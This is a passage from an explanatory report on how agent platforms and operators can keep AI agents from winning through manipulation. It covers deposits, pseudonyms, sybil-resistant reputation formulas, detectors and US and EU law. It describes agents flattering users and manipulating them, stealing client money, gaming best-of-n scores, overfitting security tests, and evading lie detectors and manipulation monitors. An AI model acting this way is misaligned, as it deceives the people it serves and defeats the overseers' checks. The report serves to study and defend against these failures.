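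Delaying scores also slows selection. In the earlier example, manipulative variants took over the population in ten rounds, which would last ten weeks with weekly scores and ten months with monthly ones. But a delay doesn't help if the target never notices the manipulation, or if the operator has already taken the money and dropped the account. Delay also makes honest newcomers wait for recognition.

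Downvotes work faster. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures showing that downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit, while Moltbook had almost none. The hypothetical spammer who gained 8 karma from 400 comments would instead lose 4 if 3% of those comments also received one downvote each.

However, operators can use downvotes against honest agents. An operator with twenty fake accounts could bury a careful post that had earned five upvotes. If agents can see who downvoted them, they can retaliate, as eBay sellers did. On Steemit, penalties for crude spam favoured bots that wrote more like people.

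### What happened when Moltbook changed its rules

The best evidence about rules for agents comes from six changes to Moltbook's instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues usually compared the seven days before a change with the seven days after it.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
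| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Maths puzzles to verify posts; looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160%; the share flagged as spam rose by 87%, from 8.3% to 15.6% |
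| About 1 March | Redesigned heartbeat checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

After the newcomer limits took effect, new agents' average number of posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57, while their other actions fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4. The limit of 20 comments might have caused this drop by stopping a few scripts that each wrote thousands of comments, but it wouldn't stop an ordinary newcomer from commenting.

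Comments across the whole site also fell, from a peak of 2.2 million a day in early February to below 10,000 a day on 11–12 February. The limits can't fully explain this drop, because they didn't apply to established agents. The token-minting boom had just begun, and many newcomers may have come only to mint.

The cryptocurrency rule probably caused only a small part of the 83% fall in cryptocurrency posts. Their share of the general community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that all other posts there fell by about 79%. If cryptocurrency posts had also fallen by 79%, about 5,100 a day would have remained instead of 4,167. By this estimate, the rule accounts for just under 1,000 of the roughly 20,000 posts a day that disappeared.

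The February 25 changes may have worked better than the spam count suggests. Posts flagged as spam rose from about 1,000 to 4,900 a day, but *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reports that posts with failed or expired puzzles stayed pending and invisible. The share of posts left pending rose from 28.7% to 66.8%, while verified posts increased only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. Readers may therefore have seen little of the increase in spam, though we don't know how many of the posts they saw were spam.

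Moltbook introduced the puzzles and loosened its rules on following at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Agents that failed a puzzle might have posted again, raising the count, or the looser rules might have encouraged more posting. Operators could also have edited their agents' posting rules that week.

### Why written advice did little

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that advice, such as the skill file's encouragement to upvote good posts, has little effect until it becomes a step in the heartbeat checklist. One likely reason is that an agent reads the checklist at every check-in but may not reread the skill file, and advice outside the model's context can't affect what it does next. The checklist also specifies when to act, which general advice doesn't.

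The results of the March redesign only partly support this. In the new checklist, Moltbook told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and posting fell by almost half. It also told them to upvote what they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. Moltbook made replying to activity on their own posts the top priority, yet agents took part in 12.7% of the threads they started, down from 13.1%. The data cover only four days after the change, and Moltbook rewrote the whole checklist at once.

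Agents download their checklist from Moltbook's server, so Moltbook could test its rules much more reliably by giving a random half of the owners a new version for a week, changing one rule at a time. However, both groups would still read and vote on the same posts, so a rule that changed the feed would also affect the comparison group.

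## How can a reputation be made costly to fake or abandon?

Bans and bad ratings apply to an account, so they do little to deter an operator who can open another one for a few cents. A reputation discourages misconduct only if its owner would lose something by abandoning it and other operators can't easily fake one that looks as good.

### A good name as future income

A reputation is valuable because it brings in future work. An agent on a marketplace can keep earning from its reputation, or use it to take clients' money and disappear.

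Suppose an agent earns $10 a round and discounts the future at 0.95. This means that a dollar in the next round is worth 95 cents now, perhaps because the operator might shut the agent down before then. The income from all later rounds is worth

10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 10 × 0.95 / 0.05 = $190.

If an agent can steal $200 on top of this round's pay but will never work again, and so loses $190 in future earnings, theft leaves it $10 better off. A deposit of at least $10, which the agent forfeits if it steals, removes that gain.

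If the agent can return under a new name and regain its full income after five unpaid rounds, theft costs it only the income from those rounds, which is worth about $43. The deposit then has to be about $157.

The agent doesn't need to make this calculation, because an operator who keeps the highest earners can select for theft without intending to. But the operator may compare earnings over a short period, such as ten rounds. In that time, an honest variant earns $100, while one that steals in the tenth round earns $300, or $143 after losing a $157 deposit. The five unpaid rounds that follow the theft fall outside the comparison. To remove the advantage over any period, the deposit must cover the full $200 difference in earnings.

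### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, develop a more general model of this choice. An agent has a rating and a track record, which together determine how much of its clients' money it handles. Each round, it either works honestly or steals. In simplified notation,

honest profit = f × v − a × k × v − cost of quality,

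profit from theft = (θ − k) × v − r.

Here, v is the money the agent handles, f is its fee and θ is the share it can steal. The deposit is a share k of the money handled, and a is the return the deposit could have earned elsewhere. After a theft, the agent either restarts under a new name, at cost r, or keeps its old name with a worse rating.

The model has no luck and no fake reviews. Better work always improves the rating, and theft always damages the agent's reputation.

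Gatta and colleagues prove that a better reputation never makes an agent worse off. But it also gives the agent more money to steal. If ratings change very slowly and there is no deposit, the temptation to steal grows with reputation whenever θ is greater than f / (1 − β), where β is the discount factor.

In their main numerical example, the fee is 6% and the agent can steal 70%. An agent that handles $1,000 a round can earn $60 each round or steal $700 once. With a discount factor of 0.95, the present value of its fees is $1,200, so more business gives the agent more reason to stay honest. With a factor of 0.9, that value falls to $600, and each additional $1,000 of business adds $100 to the net gain from stealing. In that case, a marketplace that sends the most money to its best-rated agents could be sending it to the agents with the most to gain from stealing.

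A deposit reverses this if it exceeds about 14% of the money handled, assuming the factor of 0.9 and that the deposit could earn 3% a round elsewhere.

Deposits also cost honest agents money. In the earlier example, if the $157 deposit could earn 1% a round elsewhere, the agent would give up $1.57 a round. Its good name would then be worth less, so the required deposit would rise to about $164. Gatta and colleagues also show that agents that always stay honest put less effort into quality when deposits are larger, because each job earns them less. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft.

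In simulations by Gatta and colleagues, theft was generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to restart under a new name than when it kept its old name with a worse rating, because the old name retained its track record. A ban can therefore be a stronger punishment than a bad review, provided that new names start with almost no reputation. Gatta and colleagues did not test these theoretical results on real markets.

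### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much people can cooperate when anyone can change names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the history of each name. Some players leave after every round, and newcomers replace them.

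When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who recently cheated, but when new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer. One solution is for newcomers to accept that established players will sometimes cheat them.

Suppose 10% of players leave each round. Cheating gains a player 1 point, but a cheat who returns under a new name may have to pay dues. In a round when newcomers pay, the cheat loses 2 points if matched with an established player, or misses the 1 point that an established player would have gained if matched with another newcomer. Allowing for the 10% chance that the cheat leaves before that round, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71 points. Newcomers must therefore pay dues in about 58% of rounds to make cheating unprofitable.

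This reduces the average score by about 5%. If 25% of players left each round, the reduction would be about 14%. The problem could therefore be worse on a site like Moltbook, where most agents stopped posting within weeks.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. If members distrusted newcomers only after someone had cheated, newcomers would still be under suspicion nearly all the time, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Any penalty that deters a returning cheat also falls on genuine newcomers, because nobody can tell them apart.

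### Formulas that resist fake accounts

An operator can also run many accounts at once and have them rate each other. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) studies whether a better reputation formula could prevent this. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, lists the main results in this area.

A reputation formula is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings and gives no account special treatment. PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric. No symmetric formula can always stop an account from improving its rank by creating fake accounts.

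This is because an attacker can copy the entire network by creating a fake account for every real one and reproducing the same ratings among the fakes. The copy of the top-rated account then has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score. Loiseau lists a stronger result, that no symmetric formula is safe even if the attacker can add only one account.

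A reputation formula can avoid this problem by starting from accounts that a particular user already trusts. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls this personalisation necessary for resisting fake accounts. Personalisation also leaves operators no single public score to maximise, though it gives little help to a new user who trusts nobody.

One such formula, max-flow, limits an account's trust to the amount that can flow to it through the links between accounts. If the only links from honest accounts to an attacker can carry 2 units and 1 unit of trust, the attacker can create a thousand fake accounts behind those links, but none of them can receive more than 3 units.

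Max-flow limits an attacker's score, but not its rank. Suppose the attacker has a score of 4 and a rival has 5, of which 3 units reach the rival through the attacker's rating. The attacker can split into two accounts, one that receives trust and one that gives the rating. Those 3 units no longer reach the rival, whose score falls to 2. A formula called PathRank prevents this by using only the best single chain of trust to each account. The best chain to a higher-ranked rival never passes through the attacker, so splitting the attacker's account can't break it. But PathRank ignores how many accounts vouch for someone.

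Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, applied max-flow and two related methods to 66 million real agent transactions, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. The methods rated sellers by their connections to a buyer's existing network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, which made it about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method based on similarities between buyers. Real attackers might find cheaper methods than the simulated ones. The researchers work for Circle, which issues digital dollars.

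### Who pays for enforcement?

A platform that verifies operators' identities can ban a person along with all of that person's agents. Operators give up some privacy, and the platform pays for the checks. An agent identifier, such as a number in a public registry, is cheaper, but it can show only that the same agent did two jobs, not who is responsible for them.

Deposits tie up operators' money. They also work only if someone can prove misconduct, so they are much more effective against theft and failure to deliver than against flattery, which breaks no contract.

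Holding back payment until the client has checked the work reduces the amount an agent can steal. If this cut the possible theft from $200 to $100, the agent with the five-round restart would need a deposit of $57 instead of $157. But the agent must wait for its money, and someone has to decide when to release it. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that gives this decision to an evaluator. A dishonest evaluator could favour either side.

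Random audits let a platform check only some of the work, but the penalty must then be larger. If audits catch half of all thefts and the agent keeps its name and income when it isn't caught, the deposit must rise from $157 to about $357. If they catch one in ten, it must be about $1,957. If each audit costs $5, auditing every round would use up half of the agent's $10 income, while auditing one round in ten would cost an average of 50 cents a round. Fewer audits therefore save money for whoever pays for them but require operators to lock up larger deposits.

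### ERC-8004 in practice

*ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard, sets up separate public registries for AI agents' identity, reputation and validation (independent checks of their work). It went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its use on all three until 13 May.

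| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without valid feedback after removal of flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of creating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

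Only about 7% of the roughly 173,000 agents registered under ERC-8004 had a valid file and a working service. The reputation data were even less useful. The standard doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but they can do it from another wallet. Proof of payment is optional for reviewers. A single top rating was enough to raise the median rated agent's score above 90, a threshold that a cautious buyer might use.

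*AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer who relies on such a score could put any amount of money at risk. It proposes limiting how much trust can flow from honest agents to a group of fake ones, much as max-flow does.

Owners can also transfer an ERC-8004 identity, which could let them sell a good reputation to someone who plans to exploit it. But Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which the prospect of selling a name keeps its owner honest until the sale.

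Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on any of the three main networks, though developers have built systems that could use one. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer described AgentChain, which runs computing jobs. The client puts the payment in escrow, the worker locks up a deposit, and anyone can challenge the result. It takes 11 rounds to narrow a dispute over four billion computing steps to a single step, which the system then checks. The loser forfeits the deposit. This method might work well for calculations that a computer can repeat, but it couldn't settle whether a sales pitch was misleading.

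### Newcomers, anonymity and false accusations

A reasonable objection is that these measures protect established agents. In Friedman and Resnick's model, some disadvantage to newcomers is unavoidable if people can change names freely. A newcomer can also earn trust by posting a deposit, but only if its operator can afford one.

Entry fees are especially hard on poorer operators. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, 10% of players leave each round, and wealthy players feel a fee only a hundredth as strongly as poor ones. To stop a wealthy player from cheating for one extra point, the fee must feel like about 111 points to a poor player. The poor player expects to earn only ten points before leaving, so does not join.

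Deposits are fairer because honest agents get them back. A deposit equal to the amount an agent could steal deters rich and poor operators alike, and agents that handle little money need only a small one. But operators who have the cash for a deposit still have an advantage over those who must borrow it.

Platforms don't have to end anonymity to make reputations harder to abandon. Ford and Strauss argue that the problem is usually disposable identities rather than anonymous ones. Moore (2018) similarly argues that a lasting pseudonym can support some accountability without revealing a real name.

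Friedman and Resnick suggest giving each person one permanent pseudonym per site. They compare the method to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. An intermediary checks the name on the outside and signs the envelope, which copies the signature onto a pseudonym inside that the intermediary never sees. If an operator ran many agents under one pseudonym, a ban would apply to them all. People could still borrow or buy someone else's identity, and watching when a new pseudonym appears might reveal its owner.

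A permanent pseudonym makes some people easier to track, because it links all their activity on a site. Dimitriou's *Decentralized reputation* proposes a way for users to link several pseudonyms to one reputation, so they can switch names without losing a good record.

False accusations are harder to prevent, because a stronger punishment makes them more useful to the accuser. Suppose accusers receive any deposit that an agent forfeits, and a platform upholds 5% of false claims. A false claim against a $157 deposit then earns $7.85 on average, almost as much as the honest agent makes in a round. If accusers had to risk about $8.30 of their own money, false claims would no longer pay, but some genuine victims with weak evidence would also stay silent.

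Donating forfeited deposits to charity would also remove this profit. But it wouldn't stop a competitor who benefits from an honest agent's ban, or someone who demands money for not making an accusation, as some eBay buyers reportedly did by threatening to leave bad reviews.

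## How can operators and laboratories keep manipulation out of their own selection?

Platforms can change what they reward, but operators and laboratories still choose which agents to keep, copy or train. Even on a badly designed platform, an operator can refuse to keep a variant that wins through manipulation.

### A selection procedure with safeguards

Suppose an operator promotes a plant-care app with five variants of an agent. Before looking at any scores, the operator can write down what the agents may not do, such as invent facts, threaten users or vote from fake accounts. The rules have to be specific enough to check. "Don't manipulate" is too vague, but a person or a program can check whether a pitch contains a number that isn't in the product description.

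The operator then tests every variant for this conduct, so that it can compare the leader with the others. A single threat might be enough to exclude a variant. Flattery is more a matter of degree, so the operator might subtract points for it instead.

Limiting the number of variants and rounds also helps. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied best-of-n selection with an imperfect score and reports that as n grew, the winner's score kept rising while its true quality first rose and then collapsed. The paper's method for choosing n requires a one-time sample of true quality, which an operator could get by having people review some outputs carefully.

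Wahi warns that a limit controls only the quantity it applies to, so capping the text added to a prompt doesn't cap the change in behaviour. Waiting for the score to level off before stopping is also risky, because quality may have started to fall earlier. The decision to stop should depend on evidence other than the score the search has been optimising.

Finally, the operator audits the winner with a test that played no part in choosing it.

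### What a penalty does

In the earlier model, a variant's score was the sum of its points from quality, q, and manipulation, m. The best of 100 variants had 1.12 points of quality and 4.49 of manipulation. Now suppose the operator has a detector that reads d = m + e, where e is an error with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to quality or manipulation. Subtracting the reading from the score gives

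s' = q + m − d = q − e.

This new score has a variance of 2, so the best of 100 variants scores about 3.55 points above average. Half of that comes from quality and half from the detector's error. Expected quality therefore rises to about 1.77, and expected manipulation falls to 0.

Zero here means average manipulation rather than none, so if all 100 variants flatter their readers, the winner probably will too. Winners still vary in manipulation as much as unselected variants do, with a standard deviation of 2. Because a low reading helps a variant win, the detector understates the winner's manipulation by about 1.77 points on average.

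The operator can also give the detector more or less weight.

| Weight on the detector's reading | Winner's quality | Winner's manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | −3.34 |

Quality is highest at a weight of 0.8, but some manipulation remains. A weight of 2 pushes manipulation well below average, but it also doubles the effect of the detector's errors, which lowers quality. An operator who wants very little manipulation has to accept a less useful agent or find a better detector.

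### Why the winner needs a second test

Suppose the operator rejects any winning variant whose manipulation reading is more than 2 points above average. If a winner's true manipulation is 4 points above average, the detector used in selection will catch it only about 62% of the time. A new detector that is equally accurate but makes independent errors will catch it about 98% of the time, because the new detector's errors didn't affect which variant won.

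Two detectors built on the same language model may miss the same kinds of manipulation, which would remove much of this benefit. The operator also can't keep trying candidates until one passes, because among 100 winners this manipulative, there is a 90% chance that at least one would pass the second test by luck. If a winner fails, the operator should change what produced it and prepare a fresh test.

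Repeated rounds of selection make a detector's blind spots more important. For example, an operator might start with 1,000 variants of an agent, of which 900 are honest, 90 flatter openly and ten flatter subtly. Each round, the detector catches 90% of the open flatterers and 20% of the subtle ones, and the operator deletes those caught. Because flattery earns votes, the operator then makes an average of 1.5 copies of each remaining flatterer and one copy of each honest variant.

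After ten rounds, the open flatterers are gone, but the subtle flatterers have grown from 1% of the population to 6.4%. The share of variants that the detector flags has fallen from 8.3% to 1.3%, so the operator may think the problem is nearly solved. Stopping after three rounds would have kept the subtle flatterers at about 1.9%. For their share to shrink, the detector would have to catch more than a third of them each round.

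A recent software security experiment shows how misleading a selection test can be. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search that rewrote the program around a language model. On the 30 tasks used for selection, one variant completed every task and blocked every attack, while the original program had a combined score of 46.7. The perfect score was an artefact, and the apparent security didn't carry over to other tasks. A search can produce such a score by writing details of the test tasks into the agent's program.

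Automated selection doesn't always lead to cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), researchers used one signal to guide each agent's work and a separate one to select agents. They then checked for cheating on 38 programming cases of a kind they hadn't used for selection, and later agents cheated less. They couldn't tell which changes caused the drop. Neither experiment measured manipulation of people.

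### Trials of penalties and filters

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports the closest test of the penalty idea. A language model commented on 300 poems after the user said they liked or disliked each one. It wrote up to 32 comments at a time, and a preference model, also called a reward model, picked the best. Choosing from more comments made the selected ones follow the user's opinion more closely.

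The researchers then subtracted a sycophancy score from the original reward. A small classifier computed this score from the reward model's internal activity. They scaled the penalty to vary three quarters as much as the original reward. With the penalty, selecting from more comments made the winners less sycophantic. GPT-4 judged the results separately, so the evaluation didn't rely on the classifier's own scores.

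Papadatos and Freedman didn't test whether the penalty made the comments better or worse in other ways, so the experiment supports only half of the model's prediction. Their method also requires access to the reward model's internals, which an operator who rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

Detectors are riskier in training, where a model can learn to avoid them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can make a model either honest or evasive. They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and separate monitoring that isn't used in training.

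Filters have a similar weakness, because a strict cut-off can favour whatever falls just short of it. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the filter rejected a large share of them in most tests. But in two tests, the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter had accepted.

### How accurate are tests for manipulation?

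One of the largest published tests is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. About two thirds talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to influence their views on public policy, investments or food supplements. The rest read cards with one-sided information.

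A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to use such tactics. The figure was still 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone, so forbidding deception evidently doesn't prevent other kinds of pressure.

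This judge agreed with experts in 94.8% of clear cases. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time. People found these cases difficult too, and the experts' labels agreed slightly more with the judge's than with the ordinary raters'.

Even with the accuracy it achieved on clear cases, the judge can raise many false alarms when manipulation is rare. The published figures imply that it caught about 94% of manipulative replies and wrongly flagged roughly 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of an agent's replies are manipulative, about 70% of the flagged replies will be harmless. An operator who uses such a judge to exclude variants should therefore have a person check the flagged replies. False alarms do less harm if the operator subtracts points instead, as long as they affect all variants about equally.

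A judge can also miss tactics that aren't on its list. Flattery isn't among the eight, so a flattering agent could do well on this test. Akbulut and colleagues mention DarkBench, a benchmark that covers both sycophancy and attempts to keep users from leaving. They also found that Gemini wasn't consistently more persuasive when it used manipulative tactics more often, so an operator should measure both what an agent does and how it affects people.

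*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) tested how well language models recognise manipulative text. The models scored from 65.2% to 89.7% and did worst on text that undermines a person's autonomy. They included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, so current models may do better.

One test isn't enough to check an agent for manipulation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that the models that manipulated most in one task weren't necessarily the worst in another. An agent that sells honestly might still bully people in a negotiation. Some habits appear only in conversations like those used in training, and Williams and colleagues point out that usually only the company that trained the model has those conversations. An operator should therefore audit an agent with new cases that resemble its real work.

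### Who has a reason to use these safeguards?

In the penalty example, the winner's quality rises from 1.12 to 1.77, but the score the platform sees falls from 5.61 to 1.77. An operator who benefits from quality, for instance through repeat customers, should want the penalty, but one paid according to the score would lose more than two thirds of the winner's advantage.

A company with a well-known name has more to lose from a scandal than an anonymous operator with disposable accounts. OpenAI's decision after the GPT-4o episode to let problems with honesty block a release fits this pattern. But El and Zou point out that the harm from deception usually falls on the public, while companies may face consequences only if a court or regulator finds them liable.

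Model providers can also impose limits. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task in El and Zou's study because of its political content. That rule doesn't restrict training on audience approval for other subjects, and El and Zou warn that safeguards may overlook other areas. The rule also can't stop someone from training an open model on their own computer or selecting among finished agents without training.

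### Deception under US law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. That description doesn't mention intent, so a company may be liable for its agent's false sales pitch even if it only told the agent to sell more.

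In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan argues that companies can be liable under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do, though criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

It is less clear when the maker of a tool is responsible. In 2024, the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, dissented, arguing that a developer shouldn't be punished merely because others could misuse a general tool. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC has since cut back on cases about what AI products can do, but still pursues companies that make false claims about them.

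One such case ended in August 2026, when the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had advertised an AI service that supposedly used conversations near people's devices to target advertisements. According to the National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026), the FTC alleged that they were really reselling email lists. It also accused the two smaller firms of giving Cox misleading marketing materials that it could use to deceive customers. Each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

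Fines deter only companies that can pay them. The FTC accused Air AI of deceptive claims about earnings and refunds, and their settlement included an $18 million judgment. The company's operators had to pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford the rest, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The settlement also banned them from selling business opportunities, which may matter more than the payment.

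US authorities also take legal action over fake reputations and fake accounts. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 27, 2026)* describes two lawsuits from that month, one against passport services companies for allegedly using fake positive reviews and the other against a ticket broker for allegedly using thousands of accounts to get around purchase limits. The claims in both cases are still allegations. An operator who uses agents for the same purposes could face similar claims, but these cases don't settle who is responsible when selection produces a deception that nobody ordered.

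### EU law and platform terms

The European Union's AI Act is narrower in one respect. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". An agent that flatters people for upvotes would probably fall below that threshold, but one that persuades a vulnerable person to stop taking medicine might meet it. An operator who tests only for illegal conduct could therefore miss most of the everyday manipulation that scores reward.

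Platform terms can cover conduct that the law permits. They can also hold operators responsible for their agents, as Moltbook did when it made users responsible for everything their agents do. This gives an identifiable company a reason to test its agents before copying them.
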